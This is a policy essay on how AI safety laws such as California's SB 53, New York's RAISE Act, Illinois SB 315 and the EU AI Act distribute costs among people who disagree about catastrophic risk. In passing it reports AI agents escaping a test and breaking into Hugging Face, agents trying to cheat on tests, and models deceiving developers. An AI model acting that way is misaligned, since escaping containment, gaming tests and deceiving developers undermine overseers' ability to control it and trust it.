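Gaus gives the doubter this advantage because he thinks the state has to justify coercion but doesn't have to justify leaving people alone. Critics of AI development want developers to justify what they do. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may harm a species in the long run, and that anyone who builds it artificially owes a justification beyond "we can, therefore we should." The philosopher Seth Lazar asks in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) on what basis AI laboratories consider themselves democratically authorized to pursue such a disruptive technology.

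A doubter can reply that companies do not normally need democratic permission to make a product. Lazar's question is fair only if AI endangers people or governs their lives in a way that ordinary products do not, and the doubter denies the danger. The question therefore can't settle the dispute about risk, although people who reject warnings of extinction may still care about the power that AI systems already have over them.

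A better reply to Gaus is that the state coerces people even without a safety law. If a frightened citizen tried to switch off a data center, the police would arrest him. The law also limits what a company's shareholders can lose if the company causes a disaster. A legislature that passes no safety law leaves these rules in force, which determine who bears the risk, so it owes the frightened citizen reasons too. Those reasons may be good, such as the value of invention or doubts about the regulator, but the legislature cannot accurately say that it is leaving him alone.

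Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help even if the risk is negligible has the same imbalance. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander also asked for policies that help if the risk is high. A legislature that took both requests seriously would look for rules that neither side would have much reason to regret.

### What people owe to a law they voted against

Defenders of majority rule have a simpler answer to both complaints. Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) argues that people who disagree still need a common decision, and that a fair vote gives each of them an equal say. On this view, a doubter who refuses to comply after losing the vote is claiming that her judgment should count for more than anyone else's. The same argument justifies taxing pacifists to fund the army.

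This reply holds even if the majority is wrong about the probability. It also applies to people who worry about the risk, who have to accept the result if the legislature votes a safety bill down. That makes it fairer than any argument that depends on first deciding whose forecast is better.

The democratic reply has limits. Thomas Christiano, who also defends the authority of democracy, argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that this authority weakens when the same minority always loses. Many of the people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe have no vote where the developers operate, because they are foreigners, children or not yet born. Many people who would pay for a Californian law have no vote on it because they live outside California. A doubter who is outvoted can campaign for repeal the next year, having lost some money in the meantime, but a worried person who is outvoted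 may not get another chance, because the catastrophe could come first.

A fair vote shows that the legislature has the right to impose the rule, but not that the rule is a good idea. A conscientious legislator therefore still has to decide how to vote, when her constituents' estimates of the risk may differ by a factor of thousands.

### Combining beliefs that are far apart

The illustrative rule costs $100 million a year and removes 10% of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Its yearly benefit is $10 million, a tenth of its cost, to someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.001%, and $50 billion to someone who puts it at 5%.

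Suppose a legislator represents nine people of the first kind and one of the second. If she averages the ten values, she gets about $5 billion, 50 times the cost, and supports the rule, even though nine of her ten constituents think it wastes 90% of the money. One worried person would raise the average above the cost even in a group of 555.

Not everyone would average this way. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. One alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and, for ten people, takes the tenth root. Odds ten times higher than the rest then raise the result by the same factor as odds ten times lower would reduce it.

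| Method (illustrative) | Combined yearly risk | Value of the rule | Decision | Worried people needed out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.5% | $5 billion | Adopt | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0024% | $24 million | Reject | 3 |
| Majority vote | None | $10 million to nine people, $50 billion to one | Reject | 6 |

The choice of method therefore changes the decision even though nobody has changed their mind. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a participant defended the geometric mean of odds as a sound default for this kind of problem, but granted a reasonable argument for simple averages too.

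The simple average makes sense if the legislator thinks that one of the ten is right but doesn't know which. She then faces a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 5%, and she would be foolish to ignore it just because the other nine disagree. By the same reasoning, the rule breaks even by a doubter's own standards if she gives the worried person just one chance in 555 of being right. The geometric mean makes more sense if each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, with errors as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

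The simple average is a flawed way to give citizens a say, though, because it rewards overstating the risk far more than understating it. If the worried person says 50% instead of 5%, the average value rises to about $50 billion, but if one of the doubters says zero instead of 0.001%, it falls by only $1 million. Someone who wants the rule can therefore get it by naming a high enough probability, which is close to Pascal's mugging.

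The effect can also work against safety rules. Suppose one of the nine doubters comes to believe the rule would do $50 billion of expected harm a year, perhaps by helping a careless developer abroad take the lead. The average falls to $8 million, and the legislator should vote no. The two extreme estimates cancel out, so the result depends on the eight moderate doubters.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts of extinction helps, because most forecasters may share the same biases. People also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

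A legislator should therefore use her own judgment rather than rely on a formula. She can treat the average as a warning that a few people expect something terrible, then ask what evidence they have and how likely they are to be right. If she cannot honestly put that chance below one in 555, she has a reason to support this rule. If the rule cost $10 billion and did no more good, the chance would have to be about one in five.

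### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

A policymaker can sometimes avoid this question. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people often agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because the species might yield a medicine. Both groups can support the same law without resolving that disagreement.

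Several duties in the frontier laws could attract this kind of agreement. Someone who fears a catastrophe may want developers to protect unreleased model weights because a terrorist could misuse them, while a doubter may want the same protection because a foreign government could steal valuable American technology. People who care about fraud may support a ban on false statements about a model's risks, whether or not they believe in those risks. Customers who rely on a model also have reason to want to hear about serious failures.

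Some critics of the debate about superintelligence could support a duty to disclose without accepting any estimate of extinction risk. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both undermine effective governance. But it takes the risks from highly powerful AI seriously and calls for accountability for it.

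Such an agreement would satisfy Gaus, since each person has sufficient reason to accept the rule, and it respects the doubter more than outvoting her does. But the agreement is honest only if the rule's other benefits are real. A sponsor who cares only about preventing catastrophe and invents a benefit to consumers misleads the doubter about what she is paying for.

The agreement may also break down when the law needs interpreting or extending. Supporters who care about fraud have no obvious reason to want reports of a model that deceived its developer in private and harmed no one, but those who fear a loss of control want these reports more than any others. Hardly anyone except people who worry about catastrophe supports a cap on AI systems that design their successors, so a coalition that passed a disclosure law may split over one.

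The other reasons for a rule do not have to justify its whole cost. The doubter who puts the yearly risk at 0.001% values the illustrative rule at $10 million. If she thinks it would also prevent more than $90 million a year in losses from fraud and technology theft, she can vote for it without changing her mind about catastrophe.

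## Which companies carry the burden under the laws in force

Legislators can also answer complaints from people who doubt the risk by choosing who pays for the rules. The three state laws and the EU's AI Act put most of the direct cost on a few large developers, so citizens who doubt the risk pay mainly through higher prices. Those developers then have more reason to complain, and some of them also doubt the risk.

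### Thresholds, duties and penalties

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU has a comparable tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier |
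|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a detailed safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit | Test the model; assess and reduce its systemic risks |
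| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The entries for California and New York follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, except for California's start date, which comes from the law firm ZwillGen. The Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, which predates the signed act. Greenberg Traurig's summary of the signed act matches the bill on revenue and on the 2027 and 2028 dates. The EU entries follow the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

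EU and California law differ far more in their penalties than in their duties. For a company with $47 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is about $1.4 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

Frontier developers with less revenue still have some duties under the state laws, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three texts cover only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but would not face these fines.

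The states also differ on who pays to administer their laws. California's taxpayers pay for enforcing SB 53, while New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running theirs. Neither law specifies whether the shares are based on revenue or split equally among the companies. If the split is equal, a developer with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as one with $47 billion.

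### Making those who create the risk pay

The usual argument for charging developers is the one governments use for polluters. Developers decide how powerful a model to build and profit from it, so they should pay to keep it from hurting others.

A company that doubts the risk can reply that it has created nothing to pay for. Unlike a factory's smoke, which is visible, the danger from an AI model is disputed. The polluter argument therefore shows who should pay if there is a risk, but policymakers need a separate argument that the risk exists.

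Developers also share control with other businesses. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not manage that risk alone. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted SB 53 to state that a developer has no duties for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.

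New York's amended law lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that SB 53 does not spell out this right.

The strength of the objection depends on where the danger arises. If a hospital connects a model to its drug dispensers without any checks, the hospital has the best chance to prevent an accident. But only the developer can protect unreleased weights or contain a model during internal tests. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The state laws deal mostly with matters that developers control, so Howell's argument is a better case for adding rules for other industries than for removing the existing ones.

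### What large companies can afford

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 has two tiers so that the stricter transparency duties fall on "better-resourced" developers. Fixed compliance costs are a smaller burden for a large company.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A developer can take in $600 million a year and lose several times that amount. Another that has billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell counts as small under all three state laws. The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $100 million to $5 billion in a single year would have the lighter duties until the next January.

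Ability to pay also answers only part of the fairness complaint, because a rich company that the rule will not ruin can still object to paying for something useless.

### Sparing small firms and researchers

SB 53's findings say that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." Anthropic supported this in its letter to the committee, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

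It is mostly the computing threshold that keeps small businesses outside these laws. The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10^26 operations requires an investment of almost €2 billion, so a company that crosses the threshold is not a small business in the ordinary sense. The revenue threshold mainly helps well-funded newcomers. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. Without that exemption, a university with more than $500 million in revenue would count as a large developer if it trained such a model.

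Exempting some companies can make sense even if they are somewhat dangerous. Suppose 15 large developers create 90% of the risk, 100 smaller ones create the rest, and compliance costs each company $5 million a year. Covering the large developers costs $75 million a year. Covering the smaller ones costs another $500 million, which is 60 times as much per unit of risk. If the smaller companies instead create half the risk, covering them still costs almost seven times as much per unit, but exempting them leaves half the risk uncovered.

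### The dangerous companies that the thresholds miss

The three trade associations argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and named the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They quoted the California Report, which warned against thresholds based on the developer because they can miss small companies with risky models and cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

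SB 53 avoids the second mistake, because a large retailer has no duties under it unless it also trains a frontier model. The associations are right about the first, but their example, DeepSeek, trained its V3 model with too little computation for the law to cover that model even without the revenue test. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold.

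Computing power is therefore the weaker of the two measures. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The committee expects that as training becomes more efficient, developers will need less computation to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Companies also keep using more computation, so the threshold will catch models that have fallen behind the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition puts unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, which he said applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

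Two kinds of company illustrate what the state laws can miss:

- A company that takes someone else's open model and removes its safeguards is not a frontier developer, because the definition counts only the computation that the company itself used.
- A laboratory with rich investors and little revenue could train a very powerful model and use it only internally. It would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of internal risks, and it would owe no transparency report until it released the model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

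The risk inside the laboratory is more worrying, since developers can lose control of a model before releasing it. Lawmakers could address this risk by applying the internal-risk duties to every company above the computing threshold. The change would affect few companies, all of which would already have spent a great deal on training.

Lawmakers keep using computation because a company can work it out before training starts, when nobody can yet know the model's abilities, and an outsider can check it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all favor counting computation over measuring danger. The department can only advise, whereas an earlier version of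 the bill let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

The EU gives its regulator more discretion. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into the systemic-risk tier by default, but officials may also consider a model's size, training data, test results and reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. This discretion makes officials less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it also makes it harder for companies to predict whether the duties will apply to them.

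### Whether large companies gain from the rules

Large companies may want the burden that falls on them. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, and create "a level playing field." It argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also describes much of the law as codifying practices the major companies already claim to follow. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

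These laws exempt the companies that fixed costs would hurt most. Critics suspect that established developers support the laws to burden their rivals, but the exemption makes that a poor explanation. A developer that wanted to keep newcomers out would ask for the rules to cover them, which is closer to what the trade associations asked for. A law that formalizes existing practice does give a company with a safety program an advantage over a large competitor without one, but that advantage comes from making the competitor do safety work, which is the purpose of the law.

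Engine, which represents startups, objects that rules for the largest models also affect the startups that build on them. The AI Alliance made a similar objection. The effect is probably small when the rules require only a framework and a few reports, but it would be larger if a rule delayed releases.

### Paying only after harm

Lawmakers could instead make developers liable for the damage their models do. A company that is sure its models will do no damage should find this the fairest arrangement, since it expects to pay nothing. Legislators also wouldn't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not impose such liability. SB 1047 would have added penalties for a model that caused death, injury or property damage, up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it and 30% for a repeat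 offense.

The problem, as with existing liability law, is that a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, a court should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk it took. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could then cost a developer far more than the repairs. But to set the sum, the court would need to estimate how likely the disaster had been. The dispute about probability would move from the legislature to a court, which would have the advantage of an actual incident to examine.

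### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make developers pay before a disaster, at a price set by insurers who lose money if they misjudge the risk. Careful developers could also earn lower premiums. But as Lorica argued, insurers may be unable to price the risk.

Nuclear power shows how a government can insure against rare disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each US reactor operator must buy private insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than that insurance covers. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, but one of the same size would pay for only about 16% of a $100 billion loss and about 0.16% of a $10 trillion loss.

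Compulsory insurance would also cost companies much more than the state laws do. Covering a $100 billion loss would cost at least $100 million a year if the annual probability were 0.1%, and at least $1 billion if it were 1%. A company that puts the probability at one in a million would consider $100,000 fair. Companies that doubt the risk would therefore have a stronger complaint, because they could pay thousands of times what they think the coverage is worth.

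### Paying for audits

Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires independent audits of AI developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Under the engrossed text, a large developer must hire and pay an outside auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

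These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The audit checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so an auditor can approve a company that follows a weak framework.

The public could pay instead. The standard argument for using taxes is that everyone benefits from knowing whether a model is dangerous, and a public evaluator does not need the developer's goodwill. But taxpayers who doubt the risk would again be paying, and a legislature could cut the budget. It would be better for developers to pay a levy and for the state to choose the evaluators. New York and Illinois already collect such a levy to run their laws, so they would mainly need the authority and the money to hire evaluators. There may be too few evaluators to hire at first. The California Assembly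 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that an earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030 so that the auditing industry could grow.

### Duties that begin with a dangerous ability

Under if-then commitments, every covered company pays for testing, but only those with dangerous models pay for stronger protections. Of the arrangements described here, only this one spares a company most of the expense if it is right to doubt that its model is dangerous, and makes it pay before anyone is hurt if it is wrong.

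SB 53 takes a weak form of this approach, since each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. A stronger version would set the thresholds in law and have someone other than the developer run the tests, which is harder now that AI agents have tried to cheat on a test. The first stage of testing would also have to cover a broad range of models, because a model can't trigger further requirements if nobody tests it.

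### What RAND's experts thought

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study of which legal measures experts think would give developers good incentives. The research organization RAND ran the study in January and February 2025 with 24 US experts in AI technology and policy, using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. In three rounds, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were.

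They were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they were more skeptical that most were feasible. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may act were among those they considered least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

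The results support the light duties in SB 53 better than the Illinois audit. However, experts can rate a measure poorly because they think it would not work or because they think no legislature would pass it, and these are different reasons for a lawmaker to hesitate. Illinois enacted a compulsory audit less than a year and a half after the study, so the measure was politically feasible in at least one state. The panel was also small and answered before any of the three state laws existed and before the incidents of 2026.

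### How the EU treats a company that objects

European governments argued over who should carry the burden before the American states did. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing these duties. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, and developers to follow codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany did not want to hold back their promising young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

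Negotiators compromised in December 2023 on a tiered system in which all makers of general-purpose models would have documentation duties, but only those whose models posed systemic risk would have to do the heavier safety work. Very few models had passed the threshold of 10^25 operations by then, and apparently none of them was European. The companies whose governments had objected were therefore exempt from the heavier work, but only while their models stayed below the threshold.

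The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

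Kaplan objected to the rule without claiming that catastrophe was impossible. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long dismissed warnings of extinction, so the company at least partly doubted the risk.

Refusing to sign does not release a company from the Act. If its model is in the systemic-risk tier, it must still:

- notify the Commission;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
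- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets these duties, while one that refuses has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can fine a company that fails to comply and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

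This is a reasonable way to treat a company that disputes the risk, because the company can choose its methods but is still bound by the rules. Using its own method may be expensive, since it has to design the method and defend it to a regulator that already prefers another one. California gives companies more freedom, because a company that doubts the risk can write itself a much less demanding framework than the Commission would probably accept.

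The EU also lets a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations submit evidence that, because of its particular characteristics, the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties do not apply. None of the three state laws has such a procedure, so a large developer must meet all of their duties even for a model it could show to be harmless.

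## How the arguments fared in California, New York and Illinois

California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, originally offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers that could show their model was harmless. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Developers had to claim the exemption before training, and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing that June, and recommended removing the exemption. Every developer above the bill's threshold would then have to write a safety plan and assess its model, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The bill's supporters therefore had to argue that this work cost little enough to require of every developer the bill covered.

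### How supporters defended SB 1047

The committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous". The requirements would cover only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The risk assessments resembled those developers already claimed to do, and developers would need to be able to shut down a model only if they controlled it.

The staff argued for acting early, without claiming that a catastrophe was close. They quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which had warned that rules written after concrete harms appear would almost certainly come too late. The most advanced models at the time had been trained with about a tenth of the computing power that would bring a model under the bill. The staff wrote "Possible, but unlikely" on whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and they conceded that even models above the threshold might prove completely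 harmless.

Wiener compared AI with technologies that had grown unchecked over the previous decade before anyone evaluated their risks. He also told KQED that people were already trying to commit the harms in the bill and that "it's not science fiction at all." His reply addresses whether anyone wants to build a chemical weapon or shut down a power grid, but most doubters question how much an AI model would help.

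### What the opponents answered

Trade associations said the bill was vague, expensive and a matter for the federal government. In May 2024 a coalition told senators in a letter that the federal government was already dealing with the issue (SIIA, 2024). CalChamber argued that uncertainty about the requirements would raise compliance costs, and that developers would be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. Its allies on the list of registered opponents included the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, whose members were unlikely to train a frontier model, so the length of the list is better evidence of CalChamber's reach than of the bill's cost.

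OpenAI opposed the bill, and two prominent startup investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, campaigned against it. Anthropic criticized an early version, then told Newsom in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

Academics also disagreed about the bill, so legislators could not settle the matter by deferring to experts. CalChamber (2024) publicized a letter against the bill from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. It also publicized a critical article in *Fortune* by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead the governor's working group. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill.

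Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the fullest case about evidence in an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that mass casualties were hypothetical, while discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images were already hurting people. She also argued that the science of testing was too immature for the bill to work, because developers had no standardized evaluation for determining with confidence whether their models could cause a critical harm.

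Lofgren's complaint about testing is the stronger one, because it should also trouble people who fear a catastrophe. If nobody can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, requiring tests does little to reduce the risk, however large it is. But she overstated how much the bill depended on missing standards when she wrote that firms would have to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist. The June text required them only to consider applicable guidance.

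Twelve days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). The previous week, both had joined six colleagues in a letter to Newsom. In the letter to the speaker, they argued that federal control of the physical tools needed to make biological and chemical weapons would be better protection against those weapons. They also expected that developers would stop releasing open models in California, that people would still get such models online from other states, and that the few firms covered would gain influence over their regulator.

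They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, and they called a new public reporting requirement "a positive change". But they objected to the core of the bill, for which they saw no "sound evidentiary basis".

### Amendments and votes

Wiener and the Assembly amended the bill several times, but not always to make it cheaper to comply with. In June, besides ending the exemption, the committee narrowed the shutdown duty to reassure developers of open models, who had feared they would have to be able to switch off copies running on other people's computers. It also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. Developers would have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

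The August amendments did more for industry. They removed the threat of prosecution for perjury and the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have been a new state regulator. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. However, the final bill started yearly audits earlier, in 2026. It still required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model and banned them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

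The concessions did not win the bill more votes. The Senate had passed it 32–1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed the amended version 48–16, and the Senate approved it 30–9. By then opponents were campaigning hard against the bill, and they included members of Congress from the same party as most of the legislators. Majorities in both houses still accepted the argument for early action.

### Newsom's two objections

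Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how powerful the models were becoming and how fast. Research could address that objection. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, which he said dealt with "specific, known risks".

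The objection about coverage was that the bill covered models based on what they cost to train rather than what they could do or where people used them. More research would not resolve this objection, because meeting it would require a different law that covers dangerous small models and exempts large ones used for harmless work.

Newsom's two objections are hard to reconcile, because a governor who thinks the evidence too weak for a narrow bill has little reason to want a broader one on the same evidence. He wanted firm evidence before regulating the largest models, yet faulted the bill for omitting smaller ones that "may emerge" as dangerous, which is also a forecast. That forecast had some support, since the drug-design system that proposed chemical weapons in 2022 was a specialized model.

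Some supporters of SB 1047 did not believe that coverage was the real reason for the veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom was claiming to veto the bill for not going far enough. His suspicion gained support a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the computing threshold and added one for revenue. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because it ignored small developers, he should have objected even more to SB 53. A more charitable reading is that SB 53 creates less false security, because a law requiring companies to publish their plans leads the public to expect less protection.

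### SB 53 and a different argument

Wiener's second bill dropped most of what developers had found expensive or frightening in the first: the safety protocol before training, the shutdown capability, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the compulsory audits and the penalties for harm. It also dropped the requirement that companies renting out computing power check which customers were training large models. It kept the three things Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in SB 1047, which were whistleblower protection, CalCompute and public reporting, and made public reporting its main focus.

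The justification also changed. In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments on safety testing, and that SB 53 would write these into law "to establish a level playing field". This became the main argument for SB 53, whereas supporters of SB 1047 had used it only to show that the bill's duties were affordable.

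People who doubt that a catastrophe is likely can still accept this argument, because it relies only on holding companies to their public promises. Its weakness is that the benefit shrinks along with the cost. If a company would have done the safety work anyway, requiring it adds little protection, and the law mainly makes it possible to catch a company that stops.

The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is weak evidence for the new argument because senators voted before Wiener added the transparency duties. At the time, the bill consisted mainly of CalCompute and whistleblower protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), still carried the subject line "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers".

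A hearing on September 11, 2025 was a better test of the argument because the bill's text was nearly final by then. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener calls the bill "very light touch" and Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, questions him about it.

Dixon asked how legislators could know that they would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that safety helped innovation, because a disaster would provoke a reaction that could crush the industry. When she asked for the worst case, he listed weapons, attacks on banks and the power grid, and very large cybercrimes, and said the AI laboratories themselves had raised these concerns. He also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but admitted that this was "maybe a little bit different than this bill". It is very different, because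 a single suicide falls far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. Citing a harm that has already happened makes the danger easier to picture, but does not show that the bill would prevent that harm.

Her best question was whether malicious people would obey the law or just work at companies too small for its main duties to apply. Wiener conceded that someone could always go rogue, but said that large developers can design their models to be harder to misuse, and that heavier duties on startups would have brought a different complaint. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that employees protected by the bill could warn the state about dangers their employers kept secret.

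No one at the hearing gave a probability of catastrophe, and no one asked for one. The committee passed the bill 12–1.

The opposition had softened by this hearing. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had all opposed SB 1047 outright. CalChamber now said it would oppose SB 53 unless the bill was amended, and the other two endorsed its comments. Anthropic sent a representative to support the bill. When Dixon asked why the other large companies had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

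Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. He said California had shown it could protect the public while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that the law struck that balance. The working group he had set up after the veto had provided the expert study he wanted, and its report (the California Report) had shaped the bill. But the report did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and in May 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was still calling the risks "speculative and remote". The evidence was not much stronger than at the time of the veto, but SB 53 was easier to justify because requiring developers to publish a safety plan takes less proof than forbidding a release.

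### New York's bargain

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form, and the act was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. As the law professor Peter Salib summarized it that month in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), developers that spent at least $100 million on training would have to publish a safety protocol and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against an "unreasonable" risk that their models would cause a disaster, which meant more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million.

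The industry fought the bill while Governor Kathy Hochul considered it. The AI Alliance warned that developers would withhold large open models from the state. In November a political fund called Leading the Future, whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would work to defeat Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. A campaign like that is also aimed at legislators elsewhere. It makes sponsoring a safety bill politically riskier but offers no argument about the bill's merits.

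In New York a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass changes the two sides have agreed. Hochul did this in December, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. The changes brought the act close to California's law:

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers that spend at least $100 million on training | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
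| Main duty | Publish a protocol and keep the risk of disaster reasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Deaths that count as a disaster | More than 100 | More than 50, or as many serious injuries |
| Largest penalty | $10 million to $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

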